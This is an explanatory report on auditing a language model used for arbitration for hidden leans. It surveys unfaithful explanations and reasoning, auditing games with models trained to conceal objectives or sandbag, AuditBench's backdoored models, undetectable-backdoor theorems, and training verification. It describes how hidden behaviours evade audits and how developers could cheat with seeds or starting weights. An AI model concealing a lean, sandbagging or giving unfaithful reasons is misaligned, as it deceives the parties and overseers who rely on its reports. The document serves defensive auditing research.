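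*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, gives an example of a refused loan from Australian credit data. One program's explanation was that the applicant would have received the loan with a bank account, and another's was that the applicant needed more investments. A lender could have brought any of the applicant's characteristics into the explanation by switching programs. Goethals and colleagues point out that such a self-serving explanation is still technically correct, so checking it for errors will not expose it.

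Repeated dealings can sometimes keep an explainer honest, because an expert whose explanations keep holding up earns people's trust and then has a reputation to lose. But Kessler may arbitrate only once in ten years, and Bordt and colleagues note that this incentive may be missing from a one-off exchange.

The argument is convincing for explanations of single decisions, although the experiments used small models that read tables of facts. A language model that reads contracts and letters has far more inputs, so the ambiguity is probably greater. Bordt and colleagues suggest that regulators who want to leave the explainer no discretion should require models simple enough for people to understand directly, but a model that simple could hardly assess the documents in a building dispute.

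### Fixing the method in advance

The parties could remove much of the discretion by agreeing on the method, its settings and the baseline before a dispute. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof to enforce such an agreement while keeping the model secret. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint, so it cannot later change the model undetected. It can commit to the explanation method's settings in the same way. With each decision, it then supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

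Because LIME's variants are random, a company could also rerun the program until it liked the result. In ExpProof, the company commits to one random number and the customer supplies another. The two numbers together determine the variants, so neither side can choose them.

Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A variant of LIME that first searches for the nearest case with a different outcome took almost five minutes. But the neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units each, while a language model has billions of weights, so these times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove an explanation of an arbitration award.

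ExpProof proves that the company followed the agreed procedure on the committed model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this is no protection if somebody corrupted the model before the company committed to it, which is what Kessler suspects.

Agreeing on a baseline is also hard. Kessler will be the contractor in every dispute it has with an owner, so it already knows that a baseline of late projects tends to help it. The two companies could instead require the results for all three baselines. Goethals and colleagues mention that people can benefit from receiving several explanations. In this case, the full table would show that the hearing required both events. Neither company could then pick only the result that suits it, but the table would not settle who should pay the fee.

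### Detecting manipulated explanations

A company can also manipulate explanations to conceal what its model relies on. Carmichael and Scheirer developed a test for this, called CAD-Detect, which needs only black-box access. It checks how well each of the model's answers agrees with its answers to the most similar real cases, both for real cases and for the artificial variants that LIME and SHAP generate. A higher score means that agreement is worse for the variants, which suggests manipulation.

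Carmichael and Scheirer tried the test on data about reoffending, credit and local crime rates. For each explanation method, they tested three honest models and five manipulated ones.

| Explanation method | Scores of honest models | Scores of manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

The right threshold separates honest from manipulated models perfectly in both rows. But for LIME, that threshold must fall between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor would have to set it without knowing which models were honest. The margin for SHAP is much wider. A companion method, CAD-Defend, discards the suspicious variants before computing the explanation. On the reoffending data, this restored race to the list of important factors after the manipulation had hidden it.

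The manipulated models were very simple, and some decided on race alone. The auditor also needs realistic cases of its own. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test the case of a company that manipulates its explanations only occasionally. The test cannot detect selective honesty, such as Dunmore reporting only the baseline that suits it, because the model behaves normally throughout.

### What a misleading explanation does to trust

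Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much a misleading explanation can change people's opinion of a model. They asked law students familiar with bail decisions which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail time and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and failures to appear.

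In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two preferred facts | 88% |

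All three explanations matched the model's outputs in at least 97% of cases, so this accuracy did not protect the students. An explanation can predict a model's outputs from facts the model doesn't use, if those facts are correlated with the ones it does use. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between about 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss. Six other participants could explore the model with explanations they chose themselves, and only one trusted it. That group is too small to establish much, but the result fits Bordt and colleagues' view that the examiner should decide what to ask. The law students had no money at stake, so parties to a real dispute may react differently.

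### Testing decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Even a basic check of whether an explanation matches the model requires querying it, and an examiner who can do that can measure unequal treatment without an explanation.

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023) reports that most people affected by a deliberately discriminatory model could receive a justification that held up when they checked it. When everyone shared their cases, the justifications often contradicted each other. But explanations have to be simple, and simplification also produces contradictions, so no obvious number of them proved bad faith. The paper suggests that system-wide measures may be more useful for judging whether decisions are fair.

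The swap test is one such measure, and it can reveal an identity lean whatever explanation accompanies each award. It is the strongest reply to Bordt and colleagues, although it avoids the ambiguity of explanations without removing it. The test misses leans that appear only when triggered, and it requires access to the model or to many other builders' awards. Its result is also an average, which does not explain why Kessler received $60,000 in particular.

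### Does a language model's written reasoning report what drove its answer?

These problems can remain even when a language model writes its own explanation. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and an arbitration service could give that text to both parties. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines such reasoning as faithful if it is sufficient to determine the answer and the model uses it to reach the answer. If changing "Kessler" to another name changes the award but leaves the reasoning almost the same, the name has influenced the award in a way that the reasoning does not show.

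Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences of this kind in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They used another model to suggest factors that might matter, then created two versions of each application that differed in one factor. If a factor significantly shifted the decisions, they checked the cases where the decision had changed, and counted the influence as hidden if the model gave the factor as a reason in at most 30% of them. Repeating a fact from the application did not count as giving it as a reason.

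In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. Kessler could likewise receive a plausible discussion of the notice clause when the award depended on something else.

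The hidden effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, about the size of the 0.05 lean in the swap test example. Arcuschin and colleagues found at least one in each of the seven models, although the 95% intervals for a third of the effects across all three tasks included zero. Models also disclosed many influences. Of the combinations of model and factor that the method did not flag, 83% were excluded because the model openly cited the factor. For example, six of the seven models cited an applicant's knowledge of Spanish. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 percentage points but usually did not cite it. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a lean, but a model may also have a lean that its reasoning does not mention.

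Models that judge between two texts show larger hidden effects. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers or stories and then swapped the labels. Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 on two stories moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other's source as unknown moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and it never mentioned the labels. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that models favoured texts labelled with newer dates or human authors and never mentioned these labels in their justifications. An arbitration model could give extra weight to Dunmore's eminent expert witness without saying so.

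When a model mentions a factor, that does not prove the factor influenced its decision either. Qwen3-235B referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any model. Marioriyad and colleagues tested older models and asked them for a verdict followed by a brief reason. That format encourages justification after the fact, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

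*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models trained to reason before answering were more faithful than other models but still far from reliable. In one set of experiments, they acknowledged relying on a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues mention an argument that models cannot solve sufficiently complex tasks without their written reasoning, which would make the reasoning more informative. But they point out that a model can need its written reasoning and still use information it never writes down.

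### Where written reasoning is weakest

A lean is most harmful in close cases. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' final answers were less faithful to their reasoning when the models were less certain of those answers. The correlation between certainty and faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Faithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a correct award is not reliable evidence that the model reached it through the reasoning it gave.

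*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave when they answered the same question in opposite ways under different conditions. Apart from the final part, where the model attributed its answer to a source, the reasoning was 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, though some models changed their answers too rarely to judge. Wording similarity is a crude measure, because two awards could share nearly every paragraph and differ in one decisive sentence. Still, if Kessler and Dunmore saw the same analysis attached to opposite results, neither could learn much from it.

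Models can also depart from a document they are supposed to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how leading models handled source texts that conflicted with their training. In 65% of Claude's reasoning, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and departed from it without comment. If an arbitration model overrode a clause in the building contract, Kessler could contest an open argument against the clause but might never notice a silent departure. The paper also found that models almost always followed the source when they explicitly reasoned towards doing so.

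### Treating stated reasons as predictions

An auditor can still use an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the model does when the case changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this automatically. It finds a surprising answer, proposes a cause, edits the prompt and runs the model 30 times on each version. In one example, Gemma 3 was wrong in 26 of 30 runs about the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When CHIVE renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

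Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2, which even the parties to a small building dispute could afford. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits, which anyone with access to the model can reproduce. They do not treat the resulting explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete. They also found that tools for reading a model's internal activity did not make these effects easier to predict.

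For an arbitration model, the auditor would edit the facts and the names separately. If the model's award to Kessler depends on the missing letter, adding a letter should raise the award, and replacing Kessler's name should not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a similar check for models that act as judges. It compares their verdicts and explanations when labels are hidden, true, swapped or meaningless.

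Suppose the auditor adds the letter and the award rises from $60,000 to $150,000 in 28 of 30 runs, while changing the name has no effect. The model's stated reason would then be accurate, at least for this case. But that wouldn't show whether the strict reading of the notice clause was an inherited lean, an open policy choice or hidden tuning, because the stated reason would be equally accurate under all three.

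## Can auditors find a lean that was hidden on purpose?

Auditors can find some deliberately hidden behaviour, but they miss much of it. Most of the evidence comes from exercises in which researchers train a secret behaviour into a model, train the model to deny it, and then ask auditors to work out what it is. The results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. These auditors also have an advantage over Kessler because they usually know there is something to find.

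### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Take the earlier example of a lean that needs both the owners' contract phrase and a claim above $150,000. If one dispute in 50 contains the phrase, one in 20 exceeds that sum, and the two are unrelated, the lean affects one dispute in 1,000. The chance that a randomly drawn dispute misses the trigger is 0.999, and the chance that n of them all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the auditor needs

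0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 disputes. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer, so a lean that affects one dispute in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An auditor who tests only 200 disputes has an 18% chance of including even one affected case when the rate is one in 1,000.

An auditor who meets the trigger may not recognise it. Among 3,000 disputes, the auditor should expect about three affected awards. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, trivial changes of wording altered about 5% of decisions. At that rate, about 150 of the 3,000 awards would change for no good reason, so three more would not stand out. The swap test has the same problem. Even if Dunmore won every affected dispute and Kessler lost every one, the mean difference would be only 0.001, and detecting it would take almost two million pairs.

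An auditor who guesses the trigger needs far fewer cases, since 20 disputes that all contain it would expose a large lean. But if the trigger could be a combination of clauses, sums, names or other features, a list of 200 candidates yields 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million combinations of three. Testing 20 disputes for each pair takes 398,000 runs, and the real trigger may not be on the list.

A clean result can still limit how common the lean is likely to be. If the auditor could recognise an affected award and found none in 3,000 disputes, they could say with 95% confidence that the lean affects fewer than about one dispute in 1,000. But this limit applies only to disputes like the ones they tested.

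### Exercises with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score answers during post-training. They taught it 52 invented errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to conceal what it had learned. Four teams with differing access investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at tens of researcher-hours.

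It is encouraging that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but this model was probably easier to catch than one with a single lean that appears only when triggered. The auditors could notice any of its 52 odd habits, all of which pointed to the same objective. The exercise also didn't test the teams on models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often they would raise a false alarm.

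*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One group prepared five models. Two concealed part of their ability during tests, and the other three did not but had harmless oddities that made them look suspicious. A second group had 160 person-hours to tell the models apart. It missed one of the two that were concealing ability and wrongly flagged all three of the others, so it classified only one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

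Further training brought out the full ability of the models where it had been hidden, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had hidden abilities. One group of auditors and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

Because hidden tuning may be uncommon, false accusations could outnumber correct ones. Suppose 5 of 100 arbitration models have it, and an audit catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The audit would flag 4 models with hidden tuning and 19 without it. If Kessler's expert relied on such a result alone, the accusation would be wrong about five times in six.

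Auditors do much better when the model does not try to hide what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that the AI company Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and did not flag either of the two benign models. An audit that passes this kind of test could still miss a model trained to hide what it does.

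### AuditBench and its 56 models

Exercises with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore used AI agents to audit models, including the one from Marks and colleagues' exercise. An agent can audit the same model many times, starting afresh each time, so researchers can measure whether a tool improves its results on average.

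Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make this comparison on a larger scale. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and hid one of 14 behaviours in each version. One version subtly prefers Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, which is close to an identity lean. Others flatter the user, invent citations about AI safety, or express scepticism about regulating AI when specific legislation comes up.

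The researchers made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training a model to hide them. Some models learned a behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it, such as accounts of fictional evaluations. Each model was then trained to hide its behaviour by one of the two methods, one of which worked better than the other.

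The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each investigation, it questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checked the guesses against the right answer. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

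In the simplest configuration, the agent could only chat with the model, which included giving it instructions and continuing a conversation. Each of the other configurations added one tool.

Four of the added tools are black-box. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, it continues raw text outside the chat format. A model that has learned to deny something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it in these settings. The fourth tool gives the agent results from Petri, an automated auditor that runs conversations from 106 ready-made starting points. The agent can read the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations.

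Three more tools automate prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent receives all the results.

The remaining five are white-box tools:

- Two steering tools add a pattern to the model's internal activity, one to push the answers towards honesty and the other to push them towards confession.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features that people can label, such as "AI governance".
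- The logit lens shows which words the model would predict partway through its computation.
- An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activity in ordinary language.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
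| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses captured the planted behaviour, so a successful agent could have made nine wrong accusations. If Kessler's expert submitted a report listing ten possible leans, Dunmore could easily reply that nine of them might be wrong. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would name a plausible lean in a model that had none.

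The averages combine easy and hard cases. Chat alone reliably exposed some behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. It revealed a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Adding the Petri conversations raised the latter to 41.

### Why the best tool often failed

The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected success more than most of the tools did. On models that had learned from documents, text completion in batches succeeded 86.6% of the time with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models that had learned from demonstrations. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none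 of the 12 beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tuning an arbitration model on slanted awards would mean training it on demonstrations, so the lower figures are the better guide to Kessler's chances.

White-box tools also helped on some models and not on others. Among models given the weaker concealment training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents and made almost no difference on those trained on demonstrations. On models given the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it, so these results don't mean that internal activity holds no useful evidence.

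In two-thirds of their investigations, agents that could use text completion never tried it. One model passed off fake solutions to programming problems as real ones. The sparse autoencoder picked out features in that model related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

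When a tool helped, it sometimes revealed the trigger. Chat alone rarely exposed the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write batches of user messages, some of the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to check how the model treated people from different companies. The method succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on models with the weaker concealment training. An arbitration model might likewise write claims that contain the owners' contract phrase, if the phrase was common in the text used to tune it. Kessler's expert would need permission to have the model write user messages, which an ordinary chat service may not allow.

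Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve. Their agent is much weaker than the best current models, so 58.0% is probably not the limit. But the 56 models may be easier to audit than a real one, because narrow training on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a lean that develops gradually during broad training.

### Making the model describe itself

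Two later tools improved on some of these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty-steering tool with a better version. It was tested only on the models that had learned from documents, the easier half of AuditBench, where the agent's success rate rose from 42%–44% without steering to 83%–91% with it. The original tool's poor result was therefore due partly to its design and partly to the limits of steering.

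In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report their own hidden behaviour. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a small add-on that made each version describe its own behaviour in answer to a general question. Finally, they attached the add-on to models not used in this training.

The agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations with this tool and 53% with the next-best tool in the same test. The 59% may not be comparable with Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58.0%, because they retrained some of the models after finding an error in the training data.

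Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a public replica of Marks and colleagues' model. Over 100 questions, the model's answers described 16 of its 52 hidden habits, compared with two without the add-on, but never stated the objective that connected the habits. An arbitration model could similarly report that it reads notice clauses strictly and discounts telephone calls, but not that it favours owners.

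The add-on also produces false confessions. Two models that did conceal their abilities reported something like this in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models without that behaviour also did so in 15.8% of theirs. Such an admission is only about twice as likely from a model that conceals its abilities, so it is a reason to run further tests, not proof of tuning.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base model

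Another approach is to look for what changed during tuning, with the base model as a record of how the model behaved before.

Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. These scores are called logits. For a token v after a piece of text x, the change is

Δ(v, x) = logit in the tuned model − logit in the base model

The auditor runs both models on ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and count which tokens appear on these lists most often. If somebody had tuned a model to favour owners in notice disputes, the scores of words such as "notice" might rise even in text about gardening.

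On the replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the 52 habits. The full list contained words related to at least a third of the habits, although the model had been trained to conceal them. The tokens also depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a habit involving answers in Spanish. An auditor of an arbitration model should therefore use contracts and letters as well as web pages.

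Kocher and colleagues already had a list of habits to match these words against. An auditor without that list would have to work out why "decimal" or "math" mattered. A word also reveals only a topic. If "notice" appeared near the top, the expert would know which disputes to put through a swap test, but Kessler would not yet know which party the tuning helped. Diff Mining needs only the two models' output scores, so a developer could allow it without handing over the weights.

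Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared each tuned model's internal activity with that of the original model. They averaged the difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts, translated it into words, and also amplified it to see what the tuned model would write. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it what the tuning had been about. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 tuned models after asking the models five questions. An agent without the comparison did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

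Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unrealistically easy to interpret because they were trained on narrow sets of similar texts. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, Diff Mining still outperformed the older method when two-thirds of the training text was unrelated. But a small lean added during the broad post-training of an arbitration model could be harder for either method to find.

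Comparing the models' written answers also has the problem of rare triggers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for a hidden assumption about gender that researchers had trained into a model. The assumption rarely appeared in the answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts, and both comparison methods missed it. The differences they found, such as more repetitive writing, were real but were side effects of the training. The methods also found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, so they may be useful when a developer updates a model after the parties have agreed to use it.

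### Testing how quickly a model learns the suspected lean

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to test for a behaviour without knowing its trigger. The auditor trains a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets the training change only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The measure is

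R = score after limited training ÷ score after unrestricted training

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If the training can change too much, any model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. If it can change too little, no model learns it.

Kane and colleagues first tried limited training on five models with a hidden behaviour and five matching models without one. It could tell the two groups apart, while ten ways of prompting could not. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models, in versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen. In these tests, the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly.

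The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A newer Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adjustable parameters open to training, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier searches had not found in the model.

The auditor must suspect a particular behaviour beforehand, which is a serious limitation in a general safety audit but less so in a dispute, because each party knows what it fears. Kessler's expert could train one copy of the arbitration model on awards that blatantly favour owners and another on awards that blatantly favour builders. If the first copy learned much faster, that would suggest an existing lean towards owners. Dunmore's expert could repeat the test with the same awards.

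But an inherited lean could produce the same result as hidden tuning. Kane and colleagues also chose the seven AuditBench models partly because those models showed their behaviour clearly. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The expert would need permission to train the model, though Kane and colleagues note that developers could adapt their existing training services for this without releasing the weights.

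All the before-and-after comparisons need a trustworthy copy of the model from before tuning. If the lean entered during pretraining, both models have it and the comparison shows no change. Even when a difference appears, tuning may not be the cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, says one of the challenges for this approach is attributing a feature of the tuned model to the tuning.

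### Tampering that no inspection can reveal

Black-box audits are still poor at detecting hidden loyalties that appear only under narrow triggers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that such loyalties largely escaped detection, although their samples were small and they did not test white-box methods.

Better tools might close part of that gap, but mathematics limits what an auditor can find in some models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain classes of model can be tampered with in ways that no efficient test of the finished model can detect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved for a class of deep networks that even unlimited computing power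 would barely help an auditor tell a tampered model from an untampered one.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems cover any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, if the auditor can only query the model. If the auditor can also read the weights, the theorems cover only simple networks trained in particular ways.

Bogdanov and colleagues cover deeper networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers that compress the input, the later layers must roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models do not meet the first condition, because training adjusts their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another theorem that extends to some language models, but they describe its techniques as far from practical and the models it covers as contrived.

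The theorems also concern a particular kind of tampering, in which somebody with secret knowledge can construct special inputs that the model handles abnormally, while its behaviour on ordinary inputs stays essentially the same. A lean that costs builders money in ordinary disputes does not fit this description. If it changed even one award in 1,000, an auditor with enough cases and an honest version of the model could in principle detect the difference, although this might be very expensive. The theorems are more relevant if Dunmore knows the secret and can word its own documents to exploit it.

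Language models may contain tampering that nobody can find with current tools, even where no theorem rules out detection. Where one does, inspecting the finished model more skilfully will not help, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself.

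## Can the parties check how the model was trained?

The parties can check the training, and this can expose tampering that an inspection of the finished model would miss. Training is a calculation, so repeating it with the same data, code and random numbers, on a computer that does the arithmetic in the same way, will produce exactly the same weights. If somebody altered the run, repeating it as declared will almost certainly give different weights. Kessler's expert can see that the two files differ without understanding the weights or guessing a trigger.

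This assurance covers only departures from the declared recipe, so the parties also need to examine the recipe itself, which consists of the training data, the code and the random numbers. They also need a record of the training run to check whether it followed the recipe.

The code is the easiest part to check because it is ordinary software that programmers on both sides can read. It includes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. These settings matter because a dishonest trainer might secretly lower the learning rate for a while to disguise a large change, a possibility raised in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). Once both companies accept the code, they can publish a commitment to it.

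### Why the random numbers matter

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the examples. A program usually generates all these numbers from one short number, called the seed.

A developer who controls the starting weights and the order of the training examples can abuse that control. Choi and colleagues describe a developer who picks "random" starting weights that are already close to the model it wants. In the crudest version, the developer tunes a model in secret and then presents the result as the starting point. Statistical tests of whether the starting weights look random are too loose to rule this out. The order of the examples can also steer the weights in a chosen direction.

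A developer can also cheat without faking anything, by training several models and keeping the one that leans furthest in the direction it wants. Every step of that model's training run would pass inspection. Suppose training leaves a small accidental lean that varies between seeds, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. A developer who trains 20 models and keeps the one that most favours owners can expect a lean of about 0.019.

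Choi and colleagues propose calculating the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, r is a number that the trainer chooses, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of an example gives an unrelated seed, so the trainer cannot adjust the data to suit a known order. But r is there to let the trainer run several experiments, and it can take about 4.3 billion values, so the trainer can do several honest runs and keep the one it prefers. Kessler and Dunmore could prevent this by generating r together after they have committed to the data and the code.

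### How two distrustful parties produce a random number

1. Each company secretly picks a long random number.
2. Each publishes a commitment, which is the hash of its own name and its number.
3. When both commitments are public, each company reveals its number, and the other checks it against the commitment.
4. They add the two numbers and keep a fixed number of final digits.

With three-digit numbers, if Kessler picked 412 and Dunmore picked 835, the sum is 1,247 and the result is 247.

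One honest company is enough to make the result random. Suppose Kessler picks its number at random and Dunmore deliberately picks 835. Each result from 000 to 999 then comes from exactly one possible choice by Kessler, so all 1,000 are equally likely. Dunmore could influence the result only by choosing its number after learning Kessler's, which the commitments prevent.

In practice, the numbers must be much longer than three digits. Otherwise, Dunmore could hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched Kessler's commitment. The company names prevent copying. Without them, Dunmore could publish a copy of Kessler's commitment, wait for Kessler to reveal 412, and then reveal 412 as well, so the result would always be even.

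The weak point is that a party can refuse to reveal its number. Once Kessler has revealed 412, Dunmore knows that the result will be 247. If it doesn't like 247, it can say that its computer has failed and ask to start again. A single restart does little harm. If one seed in a million would suit Dunmore, a second draw raises its chance of getting one to about two in a million, but unlimited restarts would eventually give it a seed it wants.

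The companies should therefore agree in advance what happens if one of them refuses. For example, they could agree to use only the other company's number. Dunmore could then choose between at most two results. A short deadline also helps, because finding out whether a seed produces a favourable model normally requires training the model.

### The seeds that nobody explained

A US cryptographic standard shows what can happen when one interested party supplies such numbers alone. ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method, relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of these curves in 2000, each generated by hashing a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had provided the seeds with no explanation.

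Hashing prevents anyone from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to its seed, but an agency could still try seeds until one gives a curve that only the agency knows how to break. The suspicion had some basis, since, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

According to rumour, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the wording. Solinas died in 2023. Later that year, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a reward for the original phrases.

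In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from phrases. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and reproduced the seeds. For the curve called P-256, the clock reading was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

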